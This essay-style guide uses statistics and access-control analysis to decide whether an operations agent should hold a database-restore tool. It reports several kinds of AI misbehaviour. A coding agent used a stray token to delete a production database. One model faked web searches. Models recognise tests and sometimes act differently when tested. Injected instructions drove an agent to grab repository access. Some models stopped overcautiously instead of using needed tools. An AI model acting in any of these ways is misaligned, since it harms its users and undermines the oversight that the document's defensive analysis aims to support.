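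The statisticians Altman and Bland warned doctors about this mistake in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed that two treatments were equivalent because a test had found no significant difference. Only 23% of the 88 studies had used a suitable test.

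A suitable test starts with the largest loss the company would accept, called the non-inferiority margin. If *M* is the margin, the claim that removal is safe becomes

*p₁* − *p₀* < *M*,

and the company accepts it only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below *M*. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, says that the choice of margin needs both evidence and judgement, and that no simple rule fits every case. The invented company can start from money. At two outages a year and $50,000 for each missed recovery, one percentage point costs $1,000 a year. If it would give up $5,000 a year to be rid of the restore tool's extra options, its margin is 5 points.

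The table shows how many outages the company would need for an 80% chance of passing the test with a 95% interval. It assumes that the full and narrow tools are equally good, that the agent recovers 90% of the time with each, and that their results differ on 8% of outages.

| Margin | Outages per version, unpaired | Outages, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 140 | 63 |
| 5 points | 570 | 250 |
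| 2 points | 3,500 | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 14,000 | 6,300 |

The comparison on 50 outages gave an interval from −8 to +8 points, so the narrow tool passes if the margin is 10 points. If the margin is 5, the result is inconclusive, and the company should test more outages or keep the full tool for now. With thousands of outages, the company might find a statistically significant loss of 2 points, which would still be acceptable because it is smaller than either margin.

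A careless test makes removing the restore tool look safe. For example, if the tool is broken in the copy of the service, the difference in recovery rates will be close to zero. Axelsson warns of the same bias in medical trials, where poor treatment can hide a real difference between two therapies. The company should check that the agent still recovers about 90% of the time with the full tool, and include some outages in which the tool is known to matter.

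Small losses can also add up. A company might narrow or remove one tool at a time and find after each change that the agent is less than 5 points worse than the previous version. After four changes, the agent could be almost 20 points worse than it was at the start. Comparing each new version with the original would reveal the total loss.

### When nothing goes wrong

Sometimes a test produces no failures at all. An engineer in an earlier example wanted the agent to keep its permission to delete backups in case the storage filled up. Suppose the company fills the storage in 300 different ways in copies where the agent lacks the permission, and the next backup succeeds every time. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of approximately

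*p* = 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works well for more than about 30 trials. The 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, while 50 would show only that it is below 6%. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced by 4.6, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 460 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the company needs about 470 trials in total to show that the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

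The rule applies to the failure rate itself, so it suits a search for needless restores but not a comparison in which the agent often fails even with the tool. To show that a new instruction causes fewer than one needless restore in 10,000 ordinary tasks, the company needs 30,000 runs with no needless restores. Even that limit would allow four a year.

The trials also have to be independent, and the test has to catch the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report that they found none. If the company's scoring program detects only half of the failures, 300 trials with no recorded failures support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, rather than 1%.

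### Adding up different kinds of occasion

The restore tool helps when data are corrupt, but may do harm when a server has broken and the data are intact. To find the total effect, the company multiplies the removal effect for each kind of occasion by how often that occasion arises and by the cost of a failure, then adds the results:

yearly value = Σ (rate × removal effect × cost of failure).

With two corrupted databases a year, an effect of 0.70 and a cost of $50,000 each, the tool saves $70,000 a year. Suppose servers also break four times a year and a needless restore costs the same amount. The measured effect for broken servers is −0.06, so they reduce the saving by $12,000, to $58,000. If servers broke more than 23 times a year, the tool would do more harm than good.

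The rates are often less certain than the trial results. The company's estimate of two corrupted databases a year came from six restores in three years of service, so its standard error is about 41% of the estimate. The standard error of the removal effect is about 10% of the effect. When we multiply two independent estimates, the squares of their relative errors approximately add, so the product has a relative error of about √(0.41² + 0.10²), or 42%. Staging 200 outages instead of 50 would only reduce this to 41%, so the company would learn more from outage records at similar services.

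More trials would be worthwhile for broken servers. The 95% interval for that effect runs from about −14 to +2 points, so at four breakages a year the tool's contribution could range from a loss of $29,000 to a gain of $5,000.

### Testing the hard cases more often

The same weighting lets a company test unusual outages more often than they occur. Suppose the latest backup is also corrupt in 5% of database outages. A random set of 50 would contain only two or three, so the company stages 25 with a corrupt latest backup and 25 with a sound one. The agent recovers in 10 of the first 25 and 24 of the second. The raw average is 68%, but the estimate for real outages is

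0.05 × 10/25 + 0.95 × 24/25 = 93.2%.

This is a simple case of importance sampling. In general, the tester draws cases from a distribution *q* that makes the important ones common, then multiplies each result by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the case's real probability. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q* includes every case that can really happen. If no staged outage has a slow network, reweighting can't show how the agent handles one. The result also depends on knowing *p*. If the latest backup is corrupt in 20% of outages, the estimated success rate falls to 84.8%, below the company's threshold.

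Staging makes rare situations testable, but an agent may also behave badly only once in thousands of runs of the same situation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) adapts importance sampling to this problem. The method alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the altered model, and reweights the answers by how likely the original model was to produce them. Its estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain a harmful answer only about 5% of the time.

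Their results also show how little a single run can reveal. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, without randomness, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The invented company should therefore vary the wording of its alerts rather than test a single version many times.

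The method of Angell and colleagues needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs the same access. It samples only from the original model but devotes more of its sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading toward the rare event.

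*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior using only the model's answers. The software generates prompts, then works in stages. At each stage, it keeps the prompts that produce the most severe behavior and searches for similar prompts that produce even more severe behavior. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behavior that only one prompt in 1,000 would produce. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models write excessively long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But they warn that the probabilities don't describe how often the behavior happens in real use, because the software generates the prompts artificially.

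*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test to the riskiest among up to about 1,000 times as many. These methods mostly concern individual answers, while an outage involves a long series of decisions and tool calls. For a restore tool, they are probably more useful for finding dangerous habits than for estimating the effect of removing the tool.

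### How accurate are predictions from a simulation?

The best test against real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last reply from real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write a replacement. They measured how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, then compared these rates with the rates after release. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five.

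Rates often change little between models. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation. But the simulation did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least half.

OpenAI's worst prediction was for how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error for any category of misbehavior would have been about 2.5-fold.

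So the invented company's copy of the service, including the tools and the errors they return, needs to be built with particular care. In a separate study of coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the results of tool calls. Another model compared real and simulated runs and mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access.

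Even a realistic simulation will miss most events that are too rare for its sample size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

### Are staged outages easier than real ones?

A staged outage usually has one fault, complete logs and a solution engineers have already checked. In a real outage, several alarms may go off together, the logs may be missing, and colleagues may send the agent conflicting messages. The agent may also have been working for hours before the outage begins.

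An easier test can distort the removal effect in either direction. If the agent can easily tell from the alert that the data are corrupt, it may call the restore tool more often than it would in a real outage, so the test would exaggerate the effect. But if the test database is small, the agent may be able to repair it by hand within the hour. A real database ten times as large could take most of a day to repair, so the test would understate the effect.

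The time pressure should also be realistic. A restore may take ten minutes on a copied service with no customers but fifty under a normal load. The company should use a full-size database, simulate the usual traffic and enforce the one-hour limit with a real clock. It could also add a second fault and irrelevant alarms to some outages, and base others on records of past outages.

Every real outage then provides a small check. If the agent recovers 90% of the time, it has only a 1% chance of failing twice in a row. Two missed recoveries in a year would therefore be good reason to doubt the staged result.

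### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may also be able to tell that an outage isn't real. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test runs and 333 real interactions and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the older ones from the same company, so later models may well be better still.

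Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast with GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When the test used real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified runs as tests at a rate much closer to the 5.38% for real use.

Both studies asked the models directly, so they measure whether a model can recognize a test, not whether it does so while working. Models mention that they are being tested less often when they aren't asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites one safety evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned it in about 9% of runs. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

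The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers increased or reduced a model's awareness of being tested. In some, this changed how often models took covert or unsafe actions, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little or no effect on open models' answers.

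Recognizing the test probably affects the agent's success differently with and without the restore tool, because only an agent with the tool can decide to overwrite a database. The effect would therefore not cancel out of the comparison. An agent that thinks the data are fake might restore more readily than it would with real data, which would exaggerate the tool's benefit. An agent that thinks someone is assessing its caution might call an engineer instead, which would make the tool look less useful.

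The company can measure this directly by running each outage both in a realistic copy and in one with obvious signs of a test, such as a database called "test-db". If the removal effect is the same in both, recognition probably matters little for this agent. If it differs, the company should remove as many signs as it can and treat the result as uncertain. It can look for remaining signs by giving another copy of the model a mixture of staged and real records and asking which are staged.

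### When to test again

The company should repeat a removal test after any change that could alter how often the agent succeeds with or without the tool:

| Change | Why the result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| New model, or new model settings | The agent may recognize more outages, or learn to repair them by hand |
| New instructions, alerts, time limits or tool descriptions | The agent may call the tool more or less often |
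| Another tool or permission added, narrowed or removed | A substitute may appear or disappear |
| Larger database, new backup format or new service | The restore or the manual repair may take longer |
| Different on-call hours | An engineer may no longer be available in time |

The company shouldn't wait for a new model before running new trials. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's lifetime than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed the models' instructions. If outages become more or less frequent, the company should recalculate the tool's yearly value, but it doesn't need new trials.

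A small test can show whether a full one is necessary. The company could run ten varied outages with the tool and repeat the full trial if the agent recovers in six or fewer. If the true success rate is still 90%, the small test would give a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the test would detect the change 83% of the time. It would usually miss a fall to 80%, so it can't replace the full trial after a major change.

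The company should also run the ten outages without the tool. If the agent used to restore the service 20% of the time without the tool and now does so in six or more of the ten outages, the new model may have found another way to restore it. The company should then find out what that way is, because it may involve a more dangerous tool.

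## Should a needed capability be held all the time?

The trials showed that the invented company needs a way to restore its database within an hour, and that at night only the agent can do it. They did not settle whether the agent should hold the restore tool all year. Two one-hour outages take up two of the year's 8,760 hours. For the rest of the year, the tool brings no benefit, but the agent could still restore the wrong backup by mistake, or an attacker could trick it into doing so.

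The company can choose among five arrangements:

- Keep the tool as it is.
- Narrow it, for example to restoring the latest backup over a service that is already down.
- Grant it on request for one outage, and withdraw it afterwards.
- Give the job to a person, such as an on-call engineer.
- Remove the tool and accept some long outages.

Some of these combine. The agent could, for instance, request a narrow version of the tool.

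### Comparing the arrangements

A simple rule puts a yearly value on each arrangement:

yearly value = occasion rate × removal effect × loss − holding cost.

The holding cost is the expected harm and expense of leaving the capability with the agent. It covers attacks, the agent's own mistakes and any ordinary tasks that fail because the tool distracts the agent. Suppose an agent with standing access has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million error, such as overwriting several weeks of orders. The holding cost is then $20,000 a year, and standing access is worth

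2 × 0.70 × $50,000 − $20,000 = $50,000 a year.

If the agent has to request access during each outage, some approvals will come too late. The company estimates that this lowers the removal effect to 0.65, but also cuts the chance of the $2 million error to 0.1%, which costs $2,000 a year. On-request access is then worth

2 × 0.65 × $50,000 − $2,000 = $63,000 a year.

The table adds guesses for the other arrangements. It assumes that the narrow tool halves the chance of the big error but fails in a few outages where the latest backup is corrupt. It also assumes that an on-call engineer would do as well as on-request access and cost $30,000 a year.

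| Arrangement | Removal effect | Loss avoided | Yearly cost | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.70 | $70,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Narrow | 0.68 | $68,000 | $10,000 | $58,000 |
| Grant on request | 0.65 | $65,000 | $2,000 | $63,000 |
| Give to an on-call engineer | 0.65 | $65,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| Remove | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On-request access saves $13,000 a year compared with standing access. That saving disappears if the company has to pay someone more than $13,000 a year just to approve requests at night. The $2,000 figure is based on either a duty manager already being on call, who can approve a restore but couldn't repair a database, or software checking the request.

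The result changes if staff can restore the service themselves at any hour, because the company still needs restores just as much but no longer needs the agent to do them. If the removal effect falls to 0.05, standing access avoids only $5,000 of losses and still costs $20,000, so leaving the tool with the agent loses the company $15,000 a year.

### Which estimates matter most?

In the next table, one estimate changes at a time. On-request access is always assumed to have a tenth of the error risk of standing access.

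| Changed estimate | Standing access | On-request access |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | **$63,000** |
| One outage every two years | −$2,500 | **$14,250** |
| Five outages a year | $155,000 | **$160,500** |
| Removal effects of 0.56 and 0.51 | $36,000 | **$49,000** |
| Each missed recovery costs $200,000 | **$260,000** | $258,000 |
| 0.1% yearly chance of the big error | **$68,000** | $64,800 |
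| 5% yearly chance of the big error | −$30,000 | **$55,000** |
| Only half of approvals arrive in time | **$50,000** | $33,000 |

More outages make the tool much more valuable with either standing or on-request access, so the outage rate hardly affects which is better. That depends mainly on how often approval arrives in time and how likely the big error is, neither of which the removal test measured. Standing access is better if fewer than about 74% of approvals arrive in time, or if the yearly chance of the error is below about 0.28%.

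The company can measure how often the approver replies quickly enough to leave time for a restore, and it doesn't need to stage any outages to do so. It could page the approver at 50 random times, including nights and weekends, and count the replies that arrive in time. If 46 do, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 98%, entirely above 74%.

The chance of a serious error is much harder to measure. By the rule of three, the company would need more than 1,000 agent-years without such an error to show that the yearly chance is below 0.28%, so it has to rely on limited evidence from elsewhere.

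### Evidence on holding costs

Teleport (2026), a company that sells access controls, commissioned a survey of 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders in December 2025. Organizations that gave their AI systems excessive permissions reported a 76% incident rate, compared with 17% for those that limited AI to the privileges each task required.

The 76% and 17% incident rates probably include suspected incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that 35% of respondents had confirmed an incident and another 24% suspected one, a total of 59%. The two rates would average about 59% if roughly 70% of the organizations were over-privileged, and 70% did say that their AI had more access than a person in the same role.

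A survey like this can't show that broad access caused the incidents. A company that uses AI heavily will probably give it more access and also have more chances for something to go wrong. A security leader who has just dealt with an incident may also be more likely to call the permissions excessive. In the same survey, Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 72% of organizations that were confident in their AI deployments had incidents, compared with 33% of the others. Confidence could make people careless, but the confident organizations may simply have used more AI. The survey also gives no yearly risk for a particular tool and no typical loss, so the invented company can't use it to replace its 1% or its $2 million.

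A case from 2026 shows how unneeded access does damage. Abdelwahab describes it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the blog of Railway, a hosting provider. A customer's coding agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the customer's production database. Railway offered narrower tokens, but this one covered everything in the customer's account. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its task did not require the ability to do so.

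Railway recovered the data. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests.

Making an action reversible can also lower the holding cost. If every restore first saved a copy of the data it was about to overwrite, a mistaken restore might cost the invented company $100,000 instead of $2 million. At a 1% yearly chance, standing access would then cost $1,000 a year and be worth $69,000. On-request access would be worth $64,900, so it would make sense to let the agent keep the tool. The company should therefore check whether it can make the action reversible before it builds an approval system.

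### When expected value is a poor guide

The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a bill of $20,000. A large company might accept that, but the loss could bankrupt a small one. With a 1% chance each year, a small company has about a 10% chance of suffering the loss within ten years, and if it goes bankrupt, it can't benefit from later savings on outages. Such a company could first set a limit on the chance of ruin, then choose the most valuable arrangement within that limit. The same goes for harm that money can't repair, such as publishing medical records.

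Legal duties also come before the calculation. If a law or contract requires a person to authorize certain changes, the company can't let the agent make them alone, even if the expected saving is higher. A duty can also be a reason to keep a capability. For example, a company that has promised to restore a hospital's records within an hour can't remove the agent's restore tool just because long outages are rare, unless someone else can meet the deadline.

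Finally, a company's own accounts leave out losses that fall on other people. In the Railway case, a 30-hour outage disrupted a rental-management platform's customers as well as the platform itself, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents.

Counting other people's losses can favor either standing or on-request access. If each missed recovery costs the invented company $50,000 and its customers another $150,000, the two are almost equally good. But if a mistaken restore also costs the customers $4 million, the holding cost of standing access triples to $60,000, and on-request access is again much better. A company that counts only the harm from outages, or only the harm from misuse, will get a biased answer.

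### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a form of on-request access that they call elastic least privilege. It works like this:

1. The agent's owner sets a small baseline of permissions that the agent always holds, and a larger envelope of permissions it may request.
2. The organization sets a ceiling, which forbids some permissions and combinations of permissions outright.
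3. The agent requests extra access as it works and receives it on a lease, which expires after a fixed time.
4. Extra access uses up a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The budget refills gradually.
5. The access ends when the lease expires, the agent gives it back or the budget runs out.

The agent can see what each choice would cost, so it has a reason to choose less powerful tools and return access early. The cost per minute is

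*s* × Σ *h* *w*,

where the sum runs over all the extra permissions the agent holds. The weight *w* reflects a permission's power, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination.

Parkinson and colleagues forbid any session from having all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. The multiplier is 1.5 for a session with one of these and 3 for a session with two. The software refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

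A restore involves sensitive data and makes changes, so its multiplier would be 3. If the agent had made no earlier requests, reading the backup and writing to the database would use 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute. A 20-minute restore would use 240 units, well within the 600-unit budget in the paper's example.

Other parts of the scheme fit emergencies less well. The example limits write access to 20 minutes, but a restore on a busy service might take 50. The scheme also treats repeated requests as a warning sign, so if an agent has already made several failed requests during an outage, the next one counts more heavily against it. If the agent read a customer's email earlier in the session, that counts as untrusted input, so the ceiling would block the restore even while the service was down. To fix these problems, the company would have to foresee them and add longer leases, a separate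 session for recovery and an exception that a person approves.

The scheme has an advantage for rarely used capabilities. Parkinson and colleagues would regularly propose unused baseline permissions for removal, much as cloud providers do now. A restore permission could avoid these reviews by staying in the envelope, where it has no downside until the agent requests it.

Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the scheme. They illustrate it with a short simulation, using settings chosen to make the scheme's behavior visible. In the simulation, an attacker's hidden instructions make an agent request access to one private code repository after another. The agent gets access to eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and the ceiling blocks its attempts to publish what it has read. The protection depends on every credential passing through the system. A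 token left on a user's computer, like the one in the Railway case, would bypass both the budget and the ceiling.

### Do agents respond to privilege labels?

Elastic least privilege works better if agents take account of the costs they see. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* tested a simple version of this with eight models on ToolPrivBench, where a narrow tool is always enough. The researchers added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tried instructing the models to prefer the least privilege, and using the labels and the instruction together. The models could ignore both.

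The table shows how often the five larger models turned to a broad tool prematurely, before trying every narrow one, and how often they finished without using a broad tool.

| Model | Premature: no label | Premature: label | Premature: label and instruction | Completed with narrow tools only: no label | Label | Label and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
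| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The labels alone reduced premature calls mostly by delaying the use of a broad tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one narrow tool, got a temporary error and switched to a broad one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools and got an error from each before using the same broad one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool, which then worked.

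Labels also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 82.0% of scenarios to 45.2%, often because the model called tools that didn't exist. Some of that drop came from the extra text, since labels giving an irrelevant response time lowered the rate to 67.8%.

The study can't show whether labels would discourage an agent from using a broad tool it needs, because none of its scenarios required one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often tried each narrow tool once and stopped, and in many cases it said it had deliberately avoided the broad ones. That was a safe choice in the benchmark, but in an outage where only the restore tool can help, the same caution would leave the service down. The company should stage some outages with the label in place before relying on the label. The researchers describe labels as a complement to enforced limits.

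### Late approvals and automatic approvals

A request for access helps only if someone answers it in time. If the restore takes 20 minutes, the agent has 40 minutes to diagnose the fault and get approval. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, a request sent to the owner expires after 30 minutes. They say research is still needed on how long owners take to decide.

Letting only on-duty engineers approve restores would be the worst arrangement. In the company's trial, 38 of the 50 outages started outside working hours, so those requests would go unanswered. In the other 12, the tool prevented only one failure. The removal effect would therefore fall to about 0.02, worth $2,000 a year, which would just cover the cost of on-request access.

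The opposite problem is that people approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, a figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Anthropic does not state how many users or prompts the figure covers, or over what period. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a newer figure of 97%.

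A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. An experiment in the August article provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

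The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a real database. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces most of these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the decline over a session is what you would expect if people stopped paying attention.

Two restore requests a year are too few to tire the approver, but if they appear in the same window as hundreds of routine prompts, the approver may click "yes" out of habit. The company could send them as a phone call or a separate alert that states which database the agent would overwrite, how old the backup is and how many orders will be lost. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the software take such facts from its own records, because an attacker may control the agent's explanation. Showing the approver the whole recovery plan may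 also help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

An automatic check avoids both the delay and the habit. For example, the harness could grant the restore permission only if two database checks have failed, the service is already down, and a copy of the current data is safe. Checking these conditions would take seconds, but it covers only the outages the engineers thought of.

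A model can judge less predictable cases, though it also makes mistakes. In its March article, Anthropic reported that its check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 dangerous ones taken from real sessions. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If the check blocks Claude Code three times in a row, or 20 times in total, a person takes over. If Claude Code is running without a way to ask anyone, it stops instead. Stopping is a reasonable precaution during routine coding, but it could end a database recovery halfway through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

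Access granted on request also has to end. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports a survey by Delinea, another vendor of access controls, in which 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI system's access when a session ended. Among employees, 76% had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. Delinea has a product to sell, but its figures point to a real risk for the calculation above. If nobody withdraws the restore permission after the first outage, the agent has standing access again, and the company pays the $20,000 holding cost while believing it pays $2,000.

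### Withdrawing a capability gradually

If the company decides to withdraw a capability, it doesn't have to do so everywhere at once. Suppose ten agents do the same job and all have permission to delete backups, which a test suggests they don't need. The company could proceed in four steps:

1. Withdraw the permission from three of the agents, preferably ones whose problems an engineer can handle quickly.
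2. Record every refused call, along with the task and how it ended.
3. Practice giving the permission back, including at night, and time how long it takes.
4. Set a date for a final decision and name the person who will make it.

A refused call doesn't prove that the agent needed the permission. The agent may have finished the task another way, or it may have been trying to delete a backup it should have kept. The company should check what happened after the refusal and, if the task failed, repeat it in a copy of the system with the permission restored.

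The company has to leave the tool visible to get a record of refusals. As in a removal test, the agent may then prepare for a step it can't take. It is safer to replace the tool with one that only requests access. The agent can see from the description that it will have to wait, and each request leaves a record even if nobody grants it.

The rehearsal shows whether the company can restore a withdrawn permission in time. If finding an administrator and restoring the permission takes 45 minutes, and the job takes another 20, the company can't meet a one-hour limit. It would have to speed up the process or arrange a substitute before withdrawing the permission from any agent that works alone.

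The absence of complaints after a removal is evidence as weak as the absence of calls in a usage log. If the company withdrew the restore tool from one agent for 90 days, there would be a 61% chance that no outage occurred in that time, the same as for a 90-day log. Suppose its engineers start with a 50% chance that two outages a year require the tool and a 50% chance that none do. After 90 days without an outage, the chance that the agent needs the tool falls only to 38%. Removing the tool from fewer agents limits the possible damage but makes a period without complaints less informative.

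If the company hides the tool completely, it may see no refusals even when the agent needs the tool, because an agent won't call a tool it doesn't know about. The company should therefore record outages as well as refusals. If no relevant outage has occurred by the review date, the company should stage some before making the removal permanent.
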